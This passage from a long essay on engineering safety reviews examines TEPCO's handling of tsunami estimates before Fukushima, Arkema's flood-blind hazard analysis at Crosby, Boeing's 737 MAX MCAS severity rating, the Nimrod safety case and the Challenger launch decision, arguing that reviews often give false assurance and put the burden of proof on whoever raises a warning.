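*TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) draws together testimony and documents from later court cases that show how TEPCO's staff handled the request. By about December 2007, its civil engineering group had decided to adopt the government's assessment. In spring 2008, a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, while the main site stood at 10 metres. The engineers began to study a breakwater and a sea wall.

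On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to research the government's assessment. TEPCO would keep its existing assumption about tsunami height until the society reported. Makoto Takao, who managed the tsunami work, later told a court that he "lost heart". His group manager saw the decision as a way to gain time. Another engineer, Toshimichi Kaneto, expected the research to confirm that a large tsunami was possible, because he knew of no technical material that could overturn the government's view.

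The managers who disagreed were not tsunami specialists. Masao Yoshida, who headed the department, later described himself as almost an amateur in the field. His deputy, Kazuhiko Yamashita, told prosecutors that he had thought it unrealistic to take measures against a 15.7-metre wave, and admitted he had no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers.

Asking a professional society for advice is an ordinary step, and Okuyama accepts that managers may weigh an engineer's judgement against other considerations. The trouble was that, while it waited, TEPCO treated 6.1 metres as settled and 15.7 metres as provisional, although the lower figure depended on the assumption that the government had disputed. The research then became a reason to postpone other work. In July 2009 the tsunami group wanted a joint team of specialists from across the department, but the manager responsible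 for earthquake-resistant components questioned whether TEPCO could take the problem to busy manufacturers without a definite water level. The group had no answer, because Muto's decision prevented it from setting a level.

The civil engineers could design walls and breakwaters but knew little about how a flood would affect the reactors. Their colleagues who understood the reactors were less convinced that a flood was coming. Together, they might have found measures that did not depend on knowing the flood's exact height.

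#### What the regulator knew

NISA received some of the new estimates well before the accident. In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a geologist, asked a government panel on nuclear safety why it had ignored the Jogan tsunami, which struck north-eastern Japan in 869. TEPCO had used a published model of that tsunami to calculate a wave of more than 9 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, but discounted the result because the researchers had not finalised their model. TEPCO gave NISA results from its trial calculations in August and September 2009 and again in March 2011, according to the Investigation Committee. NISA did not ask for construction work in response.

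In February 2011 Takao warned Muto that NISA might act. A NISA official had told Takao the agency could issue an instruction if a forthcoming edition of the government's earthquake assessment suggested a plant would not withstand a tsunami. On 3 March TEPCO staff met the officials drafting that edition and asked them to change a passage that could suggest earthquakes like Jogan had struck repeatedly. A draft dated 8 March added that the data were insufficient to establish this. Okuyama calls the request interference in a scientific matter, because a company with a stake in the wording made it behind closed doors.

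TEPCO briefed NISA on its estimates, including the highest, on 7 March. Four days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami of more than 15 metres into the plant.

#### Failures nobody had combined

The earthquake and tsunami cut off the external power and almost all the alternating-current supply within the plant. All three reactors that were running lost their cooling. More than 110,000 people had to leave their homes. TEPCO had no manuals for several simultaneous losses of power, or for restoring its instruments or venting the reactors under such conditions.

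Japan's planning for severe accidents, which dated from 1992, covered only causes inside a plant, such as mechanical faults and operator errors. It left out earthquakes and tsunamis, the events most likely to disable several systems at once. Operators also carried out the planned measures voluntarily.

The emergency response plan had the same gap. Officials were supposed to coordinate the response from a centre 5 km from the plant, but nobody had planned for a nuclear accident during an earthquake. Damaged roads and heavy traffic kept staff away, communications failed, and food, water and fuel ran short. Rising radiation helped drive out those who had arrived, because the building had no air-cleaning filters. The Investigation Committee found that another ministry had pointed out the building's weakness against radiation in February 2009, and that NISA had taken no concrete steps to fit filters.

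#### The defence and the courts

TEPCO's defence is that the 15.7-metre figure was a trial calculation. Analysts produced it by moving a model of the 1896 Meiji-Sanriku earthquake south to a part of the trench where no such earthquake was on record. A spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International in 2011 that the company had done this voluntarily, under severe assumptions and without a reasonable model of the wave's source. He also denied that NISA had told TEPCO to prepare for larger tsunamis. According to a TEPCO timeline, the company's survey of tsunami sediments found no trace of the Jogan tsunami in the south of Fukushima Prefecture.

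This shows that the height was uncertain, but not that 6.1 metres was safe. A lack of sediment in one area can't rule out an earthquake of a different kind, and a historical record with no large tsunami is weak evidence about events that may be centuries apart.

Two early investigations found that the Fukushima disaster was foreseeable. In 2012, a Japanese parliamentary commission found that regulators and TEPCO's management had "deliberately postponed" decisions (Common Dreams, *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel*, 2012). Carnegie Endowment (2012) concluded that the accident was preventable and that Japanese methods for assessing tsunamis lagged behind international standards, partly because they gave too little weight to evidence of past floods in the region.

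The courts have reached different answers, partly because they faced different legal questions. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state did not have to compensate evacuees, according to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association. Lower courts have since followed its reasoning that the accident might well have happened even if the government had ordered protective measures. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports that a court in Osaka relied on that ruling in September 2026 to clear the state, but ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 plaintiffs. The reasoning is less convincing for a backup generator on high ground than for a sea wall, which fails if the wave is higher or comes from another direction than the designers expected.

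In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen in a lawsuit brought by its shareholders, probably the largest award in Japanese history. The court found that the government's 2002 assessment had considerable scientific reliability, and that nuclear operators had a duty to prevent an accident even if the possibility was remote, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022).

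Both 2025 rulings favoured the executives. In March the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former vice president, Ichiro Takekuro, on criminal negligence charges. It held that a tsunami of that size was unforeseeable, Newsday reports. The judges also doubted the credibility of the 2002 assessment, according to Japan Press Weekly (2025), a Communist Party newspaper that criticised the ruling. In June the Tokyo High Court overturned the shareholders' award. It decided that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal.

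Toshikazu Kino, the presiding judge in the June ruling, nevertheless said that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A court deciding whether to punish executives or make them pay trillions of yen has good reason to require strong evidence that they should have foreseen the harm. Much weaker evidence can justify action in a safety review, because the first response may be only a study and a few temporary precautions. The 2025 rulings therefore do little to settle whether TEPCO should have taken those precautions in 2008.

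### Arkema at Crosby

TEPCO's engineers had calculated the height of the flood, but the hazard analysis for Arkema's chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, did not mention flooding, even though the whole site lay in a floodplain.

Arkema's Crosby plant made organic peroxides, some of which decompose and catch fire unless they stay cold. It kept those in seven refrigerated warehouses. In November 2013 a team of five, including engineers and operators, analysed what could make the warehouses too warm. It considered a failed compressor, a refrigerant leak and a loss of power. *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby* (2018), the Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, reconstructs how the team scored the loss of power.

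The team rated power loss as frequent, meaning several times in ten years, with consequences that could include irreversible injuries. Without safeguards, the risk was intolerable under the company's rules. The team then credited the safeguards with four levels of risk reduction: two for the emergency generators, one for a liquid nitrogen system that could cool the warehouses, and one for moving the peroxides to another building or a refrigerated trailer. In this type of analysis, each level conventionally stands for a tenfold reduction, so four levels amount to a factor of 10,000. With that credit, the risk was rated tolerable, and the team recommended nothing further.

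Arkema's own manual barred credit for a safeguard that the initiating event could disable, and it listed floods as possible initiating events. But the team asked what would happen if the power failed without asking why it might fail. The generators were independent of a compressor fault or a fallen power line, but not of a flood.

#### The maps and the insurer

Public federal flood maps covered the site. The 1985 map showed minimal risk, but a 2007 revision put the warehouses inside the 100-year floodplain, which has a 1% chance of flooding in any year. Arkema did not add the new map to its safety information. In 2014, a year after the warehouse analysis, the company began to require its hazard analysis teams to consider natural hazards such as floods.

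In September 2016 Arkema's insurer, FM Global, reported that the plant was susceptible to flooding from a nearby ditch. It estimated that a 500-year flood would cause five times the property damage of a 100-year flood and 16 times the business interruption. Its overall risk score for the plant was in the bottom quarter of comparable sites. But it made no recommendation about flooding and was satisfied with the changes Arkema made on other matters. The plant manager who had met the insurer's engineers retired early in 2017, and his interim replacement did not know about the report. Arkema changed insurers the same year.

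Employees judged the flood danger from memory. They recalled no more than about two feet of water on the site and named Tropical Storm Allison in 2001 as the worst case. But nearby rain gauges had recorded 2.7 inches over two days during Allison, compared with 13 inches in a storm in October 2015 and 23 inches in 1994.

The river records also cast doubt on the map's percentages. The nearest water gauge had recorded three 100-year floods since 1994. If such floods really had a 1% chance each year, only about one 23-year period in 650 would have three or more. The period begins in a year with an exceptional storm, which makes the result look more surprising than it should, but the percentages still deserved less trust than a team would normally give them.

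#### The flood and the findings

In late August 2017 Hurricane Harvey dropped 26.5 inches of rain near the plant in two days. The water rose more than two feet above the 500-year flood level. It reached the main transformers early on 28 August, and workers had to switch off the emergency generators for their own safety. The flood also submerged the nitrogen piping. Workers moved more than 350,000 pounds of peroxides into nine refrigerated trailers, but could not get three of them to higher ground before the water threatened their fuel tanks. Those three burned over the next few days, and emergency crews deliberately burned the other six. Twenty-one people sought medical attention, and more than 200 residents stayed away from their homes for a week.

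One flood had thus removed all four levels of credit. CSB simulated an assessment with the flood as the initiating event, rating such a flood as rare but giving the safeguards no credit. Arkema's own policy would have required the company to consider reducing the resulting risk.

A team that considered flooding and followed the usual guidance could still have lost the warehouses. The investigators judged that the existing safeguards would probably have been adequate for a 100-year flood. A construction standard from the American Society of Civil Engineers would have put critical equipment at 54 feet above sea level, but the water reached about 54.5 feet. The EPA's practice for its own critical buildings would have put it at 55 feet, which might have been enough.

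A cheaper measure might have saved the peroxides. The trailers would probably have stayed cold if all nine had reached the high ground early and workers had been able to stay to monitor them. Arkema could have planned this without knowing exactly how high the flood would rise. Instead, its workers improvised the move while the water disabled their forklifts and trucks.

CSB's *Arkema Inc. Chemical Plant Fire* recommends that industry guidance tell companies to treat flood maps as safety information and to look for single events that could disable several safeguards.

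### The EPA's 2024 rule

When the EPA wrote its accident prevention rule in 1996, it agreed that companies must consider floods and earthquakes. It left them out of the rule's text to match OSHA's wording, and because it believed that a properly conducted hazard analysis would normally cover them. This did not happen at Crosby. The European Union made the duty to consider them explicit in 2012, when it updated its directive on major chemical accidents.

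EPA says it tightened its requirements in January 2017, but then paused key provisions and removed or modified several of them in 2019. The 2024 rule described earlier tightened the requirements again by making facilities evaluate natural hazards and explain why they declined recommendations.

The revision that EPA proposed in February 2026 would change the provisions on natural hazards and power loss as well as the reporting duty, according to the agency's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*. It would also remove a requirement for some existing plants to analyse safer technologies, according to *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. EPA held a virtual hearing on 10 March, and Williams Mullen describes the agency as pushing to finish quickly, but the proposal was still pending in August.

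Opponents argue that companies will not reliably plan for natural hazards unless a rule requires it. Nearly a third of the plants under the programme are in areas at risk, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*. The group also wants to keep the requirements for backup power for monitoring equipment.

The Crosby accident supports the opponents on the duty to evaluate, but the 2024 rule would not have applied to the warehouses there. Arkema considered only two chemicals on the site to be covered by the EPA's programme, and organic peroxides were not among them. After the accident, the CSB repeated its 2002 recommendation that the EPA cover reactive chemicals.

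The duty to explain declined recommendations would have made no difference either. Neither Arkema's team nor its insurer made a recommendation about floods, so the company had none to decline. Companies usually screen out a hazard before anyone makes a recommendation about it. To catch these hazards, a rule would have to make companies list the ones they dropped, with the estimated frequency of each and the assumption behind it. An inspector could then add up the frequencies and look for a single event that would undermine several of the estimates.

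## Hazards rated too low or never resolved

After screening, reviewers usually set priorities by rating how bad the outcome of each remaining hazard would be, often together with how likely it is. A high rating leads to more analysis, backup equipment and closer attention from the regulator. A hazard with a low rating gets little of this, but because it stays on the list, the review appears to have dealt with it.

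### How a rating works

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, classes equipment failures by their effect and sets a maximum frequency for each class. These are the three most serious:

| Rating | Typical effect | Maximum frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A crew that may not cope, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
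| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours, and never from a single failure |

Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours. One sensor is enough if the effect is rated major. If the effect is rated catastrophic, false readings are 10,000 times too frequent and relying on one sensor breaks the rule on single failures, so the designer has to add a second sensor and compare the two. If the sensors fail independently, both will give false readings in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. An engineer who wants the second sensor therefore has to argue successfully for a higher severity rating.

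A hazard's rating often depends on how people will respond to it. A fault that is a nuisance when pilots correct it within seconds can destroy the aircraft if they misread it. An analyst who assumes a quick response lowers the rating, and a lower rating means people do less work to check whether that response is realistic.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them differently, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor near the nose showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

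Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if MCAS activated at the wrong moment, and rated the effect in normal flight as major. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), that rating was too low to require a second sensor. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is harshly critical, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test records.

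The rating relied on pilots reacting within about four seconds. That is the reaction time used in FAA guidance for a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the trim motor drives the tail towards the limit of its travel, and Boeing assumed that a false MCAS activation would feel the same to pilots. In November 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic, because the aircraft was by then going too fast to recover. Boeing recorded this in an internal document in July 2015 and repeated it in later versions until 2018. Boeing never told the FAA about the finding, and no rule required it to.

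One slow reaction showed that the severity of the failure depended on the reaction time, although it couldn't show how often airline pilots would be slow. Boeing therefore had good reason to find out how long ordinary crews would take. There was little evidence for the four-second figure. An international panel of regulators later found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on reaction times. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing had not evaluated all the alarms that could accompany the failure. A faulty sensor could also make the control column shake and the speed and altitude displays show false readings, leaving the crew with several apparent problems at once.

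Boeing was also trying to keep pilot training short. In June 2013 a group of employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing trim system, because presenting it as new might mean "greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The hazard rating therefore depended on a fast response from pilots, most of whom didn't know MCAS existed.

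#### The redesign and the questions from staff

MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in conditions that airliners rarely meet. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees per activation, about four times as far as before. Later that day, the FAA official agreed to the change in the manual without knowing about the redesign.

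The international panel found that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment still did not describe the low-speed version. Boeing says it told regulators about the wider range many times, and that FAA staff saw the system working during flight tests. Both accounts can be true, because the people who watch a test flight may not be the ones who assess the paperwork.

The safety analysis also treated a false activation as a single movement, even though MCAS could act again after the pilot corrected it, for as long as the sensor reading stayed high. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot complained that MCAS was countering his attempts to trim the aircraft, the same engineer recommended a closer look. In emails about related questions that month, one colleague incorrectly wrote that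 MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor was faulty. Another doubted that repeated activation was a safety issue, except that a pilot who fought MCAS might over time end up in "a large mistrim".

Participants in a meeting on 22 June considered a falsely high sensor reading and decided against a redesign. According to the minutes, other systems would also react to the fault, and MCAS was small in comparison. But those other reactions were alarms that would make it harder for a crew to recognise what MCAS was doing.

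Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its experts and pilots had judged that crews could manage the condition with well-understood techniques. One Lion Air crew gave this some support by landing safely after a false activation on the flight before the first crash. But the NTSB found that neither that crew nor the crews of the two flights that crashed responded as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are a small sample, but a major rating is justified only if almost every crew copes.

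Boeing had also built a more cautious version of MCAS for the KC-46, its refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser once per activation, and the pilot could stop it by pulling back on the stick. CNN counted at least 216 reports to the FAA since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

#### Review by the manufacturer

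The FAA authorises some of Boeing's employees to check compliance on its behalf, because they know the design well and the agency doesn't have the staff to check every part of an airliner itself. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX. It at first kept the approval of two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but delegated both in the last few months before it certified the aircraft in March 2017.

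The engineer who asked about the single sensor was one of these authorised employees. He raised his concerns inside Boeing but not with the FAA. Another authorised employee had accepted the plan to present MCAS as an addition to the trim system. Certification produced 88 issue papers, which examine particular features of an aircraft, and none was specifically about MCAS. The international panel believed that FAA specialists would probably have required an issue paper on MCAS if they had fully understood the system.

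#### After the first crash

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS activate more than 20 times. The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fault would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every two or three years.

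The aircraft's certification had implied a far lower risk. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would log 432 million hours. Over that time, a failure that met the limit for catastrophic effects would cause, on average, less than half a crash.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, reasoning that the reminder to pilots would contain the risk for a few months. The reminder again relied on crews recognising the fault quickly. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false activation, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. A draft FAA review from February 2019 had found gaps in what Boeing told the agency about MCAS but no breach of the rules.

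Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, including any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, and to report changes. For critical design features, the FAA may not delegate the review of a safety assessment until it has itself checked the assumptions about human behaviour. The Act also directed the agency to require assessments of significant design changes, using realistic pilot response times and considering the effect on the whole aircraft.

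These provisions would have applied to the 10-second test result, the four-second assumption and the change to 2.5 degrees. Delegation continues, however, and a feature counts as critical only if its failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, so the extra scrutiny still depends on how severe the failure is judged to be. Under the Act, the FAA makes that judgement, and its staff will need to know enough about a feature to doubt a manufacturer that rates the failure as less severe.

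### The Nimrod safety case

The hazard that destroyed an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 had no rating for part of the safety review. Fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, reached a hot-air duct in an enclosed bay and caught fire. The crew could not get to the fire, and all 14 people aboard died.

British regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002. The Nimrod's safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the official review published in the London Review of Books. According to Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

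BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The fire hazard from the duct, numbered H73, was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, the company recommended only "further work". At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team had not read the reports carefully enough to notice. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

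The ministry's team then classed H73, one of the outstanding hazards, as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader, Baber, later said that it had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action. H73 lost its priority because of its estimated likelihood, although everyone could see that a fire would be disastrous. On the MAX, by contrast, Boeing had underestimated the severity of the hazard.

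The safety case put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. That conflicted with the fleet's own records, which showed about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006. If the estimate was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks would be expected over 30 million hours of flying.

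Other entries were false. The safety case credited the bay with a fire detection and suppression system that did not exist. It also stated that the duct was in use only while the engines were starting, when crews used it routinely throughout a flight. Aircrew or mechanics could have corrected this in minutes, but nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, worked on the safety case, and few people there knew it existed.

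In November 2004, while the project was still under way, a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave called this a missed "wake up call". He blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. But the aircraft had changed in that time. In about 1979 British Aerospace added the air-conditioning unit that kept the duct hot, and in about 1989 it added permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling.

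BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident would never finally be determined, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The company had a point, because enemy forces cut short the examination of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. But whichever leak fed the fire, the safety case had left H73 open, and the people who approved it had not read it properly.

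The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations and set up an independent military regulator in April 2010, according to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (2014). It rejected his proposal to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". He had hoped the new name would stop their writers from starting by assuming that the aircraft was safe.

### Confidence without information

The Nimrod project consumed four years of skilled work and left the people in charge more confident than before. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, give this problem a name. A safety activity is "probatively blind" if it gives people confidence out of proportion to what it tells them about real problems. They set three conditions:

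- it is a specific activity, carried out at a particular time;
- people intend or believe that it will provide new information about safety;
- it doesn't change what the organisation's decision-makers believe.

The label "blind" applies to one use of a method by particular people, so a hazard study can be blind at one plant and informative at another. It doesn't apply where nobody did the safety analysis. That exclusion doesn't cover NASA, which had spent heavily on safety analysis before its managers overruled engineers ahead of the Challenger disaster.

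An approval is weak evidence that a design is safe if the review rarely rejects dangerous designs. Suppose 10 out of 100 aircraft designs have a fatal flaw, and a review approves 86 of the 90 sound designs. If it also approves nine of the flawed ones, 9.5% of the approved designs are flawed, barely less than the original 10%. If it approves only one flawed design, the share falls to about 1.1%. The approval for any one design may look the same in both cases, so a manager has to know how often the review would have rejected a dangerous design to judge how much to rely on it.

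The third condition can't by itself prove that a review was blind, because a good review of a safe aircraft will often leave everyone's beliefs unchanged. Rae and Alexander chose the condition because outsiders can usually judge only in hindsight whether a belief was correct. They picked four major accidents to study because existing accounts already treated mistaken beliefs about safety as important. From these cases they can show that the phenomenon occurs and what it looks like, but not how common it is among reviews that weren't followed by an accident.

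The 737 MAX fits the idea less well than the Nimrod does, because Boeing's simulator test revealed danger and its engineers asked the right questions. The June 2016 meeting fits better. The participants discussed the fault and left reassured without testing whether a crew could handle it.

### The case for writing it down

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", but he wanted to keep safety cases. His review recommended shorter ones, written in-house with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. In his 2017 speech he described safety cases as "invaluable" when properly used. Britain's nuclear site licences still require them, according to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*.

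Supporters argue that writing a safety case forces people to state their assumptions so that others can challenge them, and that only a strong case will withstand a skilled challenger. The Military Aviation Authority adopts this argument from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. Kelly warned that organisations often train people to write safety cases but neglect the skills needed to criticise them. Rae and Alexander concede that trying to prove a design safe can expose ambiguous requirements or faults in the design.

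The Nimrod case offers some evidence for this view. BAE Systems had marked the hazards as open in its reports, so a careful reader could have found the gap before the aircraft flew to Afghanistan. A reader could also have checked the false claim about fire suppression, as investigators did after the crash. Writing the claims down made the errors possible to find, but nobody with the authority to reject the document was looking for them. The full safety case was also available only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

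The 737 MAX suggests what can happen when no single argument covers the safety of the whole aircraft. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a separate case for their own part. The FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, through different groups, and no rule required an assessment of the aircraft's operational safety as a whole. A single document might have shown together that MCAS could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, that it relied on one sensor, and that Boeing assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. But Boeing would have written that document, and the simulator test in which a pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond would have helped only if Boeing had chosen to include it.

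There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Senior executives told the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that they had been surprised by how valuable employees' contributions to safety cases were, which is encouraging but anecdotal. More broadly, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) argue in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that safety research is stagnating for lack of empirical progress, and that researchers should study everyday work more and accidents less.

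An organisation could gather some of this evidence itself by planting a few known errors in a copy of the safety case before a review, such as a reference to a fire extinguisher the aircraft doesn't have, and counting how many the reviewers find. If they approve the copy without finding any, managers will learn, before anyone relies on the reviewers' approval, that it gives little assurance of safety.

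## Warnings rejected for lack of proof

A reviewer can understand a warning and still reject it because nobody has proved it. Whether that is reasonable depends on who carries the burden of proof. Normally the operator must show that the system is safe, and work stops while doubt remains. If the person raising the hazard must prove it instead, work continues despite the same doubt. Reviewers can switch between these rules without saying so, or even noticing.

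A simple calculation shows how much proof a decision to wait requires. Suppose that waiting costs D and removes the danger, that an accident costs L, and that going ahead has a probability p of causing one. Waiting is the better choice whenever

p × L > D, or p > D/L

If an accident would do 1,000 times as much harm as a delay, a 0.1% chance of it is enough to justify waiting. A manager who wants to be 95% sure of an accident before postponing is treating the delay as almost as bad as the accident. The probability needed to justify waiting is higher if waiting removes only part of the danger or causes harm of its own, but it rarely comes close to proof.

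Schedule pressure distorts this comparison. A manager with a launch date to meet feels the effects of a delay immediately, while an accident is still hypothetical. Both of NASA's space shuttle disasters followed decisions in which engineers had to prove there was a danger.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, were meant to seal each joint as the motor ignited. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center ran the booster project.

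Thiokol's engineers had worried about the seals for months. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, that a seal failure could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Marshall imposed a formal constraint on launches that month, but Lawrence Mulloy, its booster project manager, waived it six times in a row. In December another Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, proposed closing the O-ring problem in NASA's tracking system while the company was still looking for a fix. When the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, staff at Marshall recorded the problem as closed, an entry Mulloy later called an error.

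#### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. The coldest previous launch was in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F by Thiokol's calculation. After that flight Boisjoly had seen jet-black grease between the two rings of a joint, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. He thought cold rubber would be slower to seal the gap, and compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack.

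In a teleconference that began at 8:45 p.m., Lund recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the replies from testimony. One participant pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Another asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't, although he had been trying to get better data since October. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing ones. He recalled arguing that NASA might not be able to launch until April under such a rule.

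Mulloy had a point, because nobody had seen a seal fail at 53°F, which was only the limit of past experience. An O-ring had worked at 30°F in a test device, though the device wasn't a real joint. Mulloy also relied on a lower limit of 40°F, which he took to apply to the average temperature of the propellant. If so, a booster could meet the limit with its seals frozen. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, called that reading asinine, because so much propellant would barely cool in several hours at 100 below zero.

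Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation. They told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol now recommended launching.

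Earlier that evening, the engineers had argued for waiting because the data were inconclusive. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He said he realised this only days later. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have found such proof. Five of the seals held the next morning, so it was not true that the cold would make them all fail. Doubts are easy to overrule when there are no figures to support them, and in 2025 OpenAI likewise released an update to its GPT-4o model despite testers' doubts.

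At the end of the call, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about the ships that would recover the boosters. Mulloy didn't mention the seals because he considered that question resolved at his own level. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

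#### Two ways to draw the chart

The managers had looked for a temperature effect only among flights with damaged seals. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The commission added the flights without damage:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with seal damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the cutoff of four flights was chosen after seeing the results. But the pattern was visible in records NASA and Thiokol already had. The University of Waterloo uses the episode to teach students what can happen when they judge a trend from only part of the data.

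Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis in 1989, using 23 launches before the accident. They fitted a logistic regression, which relates the odds of damage to temperature:

log[p/(1 − p)] = a + bT

Here p is the probability of damage, T is the temperature, and a and b are numbers estimated from the flights. If b is negative, damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. They fitted one version to the number of damaged O-rings on each flight and another to whether the flight had any damage, and found strong evidence of a temperature effect. Since most damaged seals still held, they used a probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance that a joint would fail catastrophically. At 31°F, the temperature at launch, the estimated chance was at least 13%. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

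On those figures, waiting would have lowered the risk by about 11 percentage points, so launching made sense only if the delay was more than about a ninth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew.

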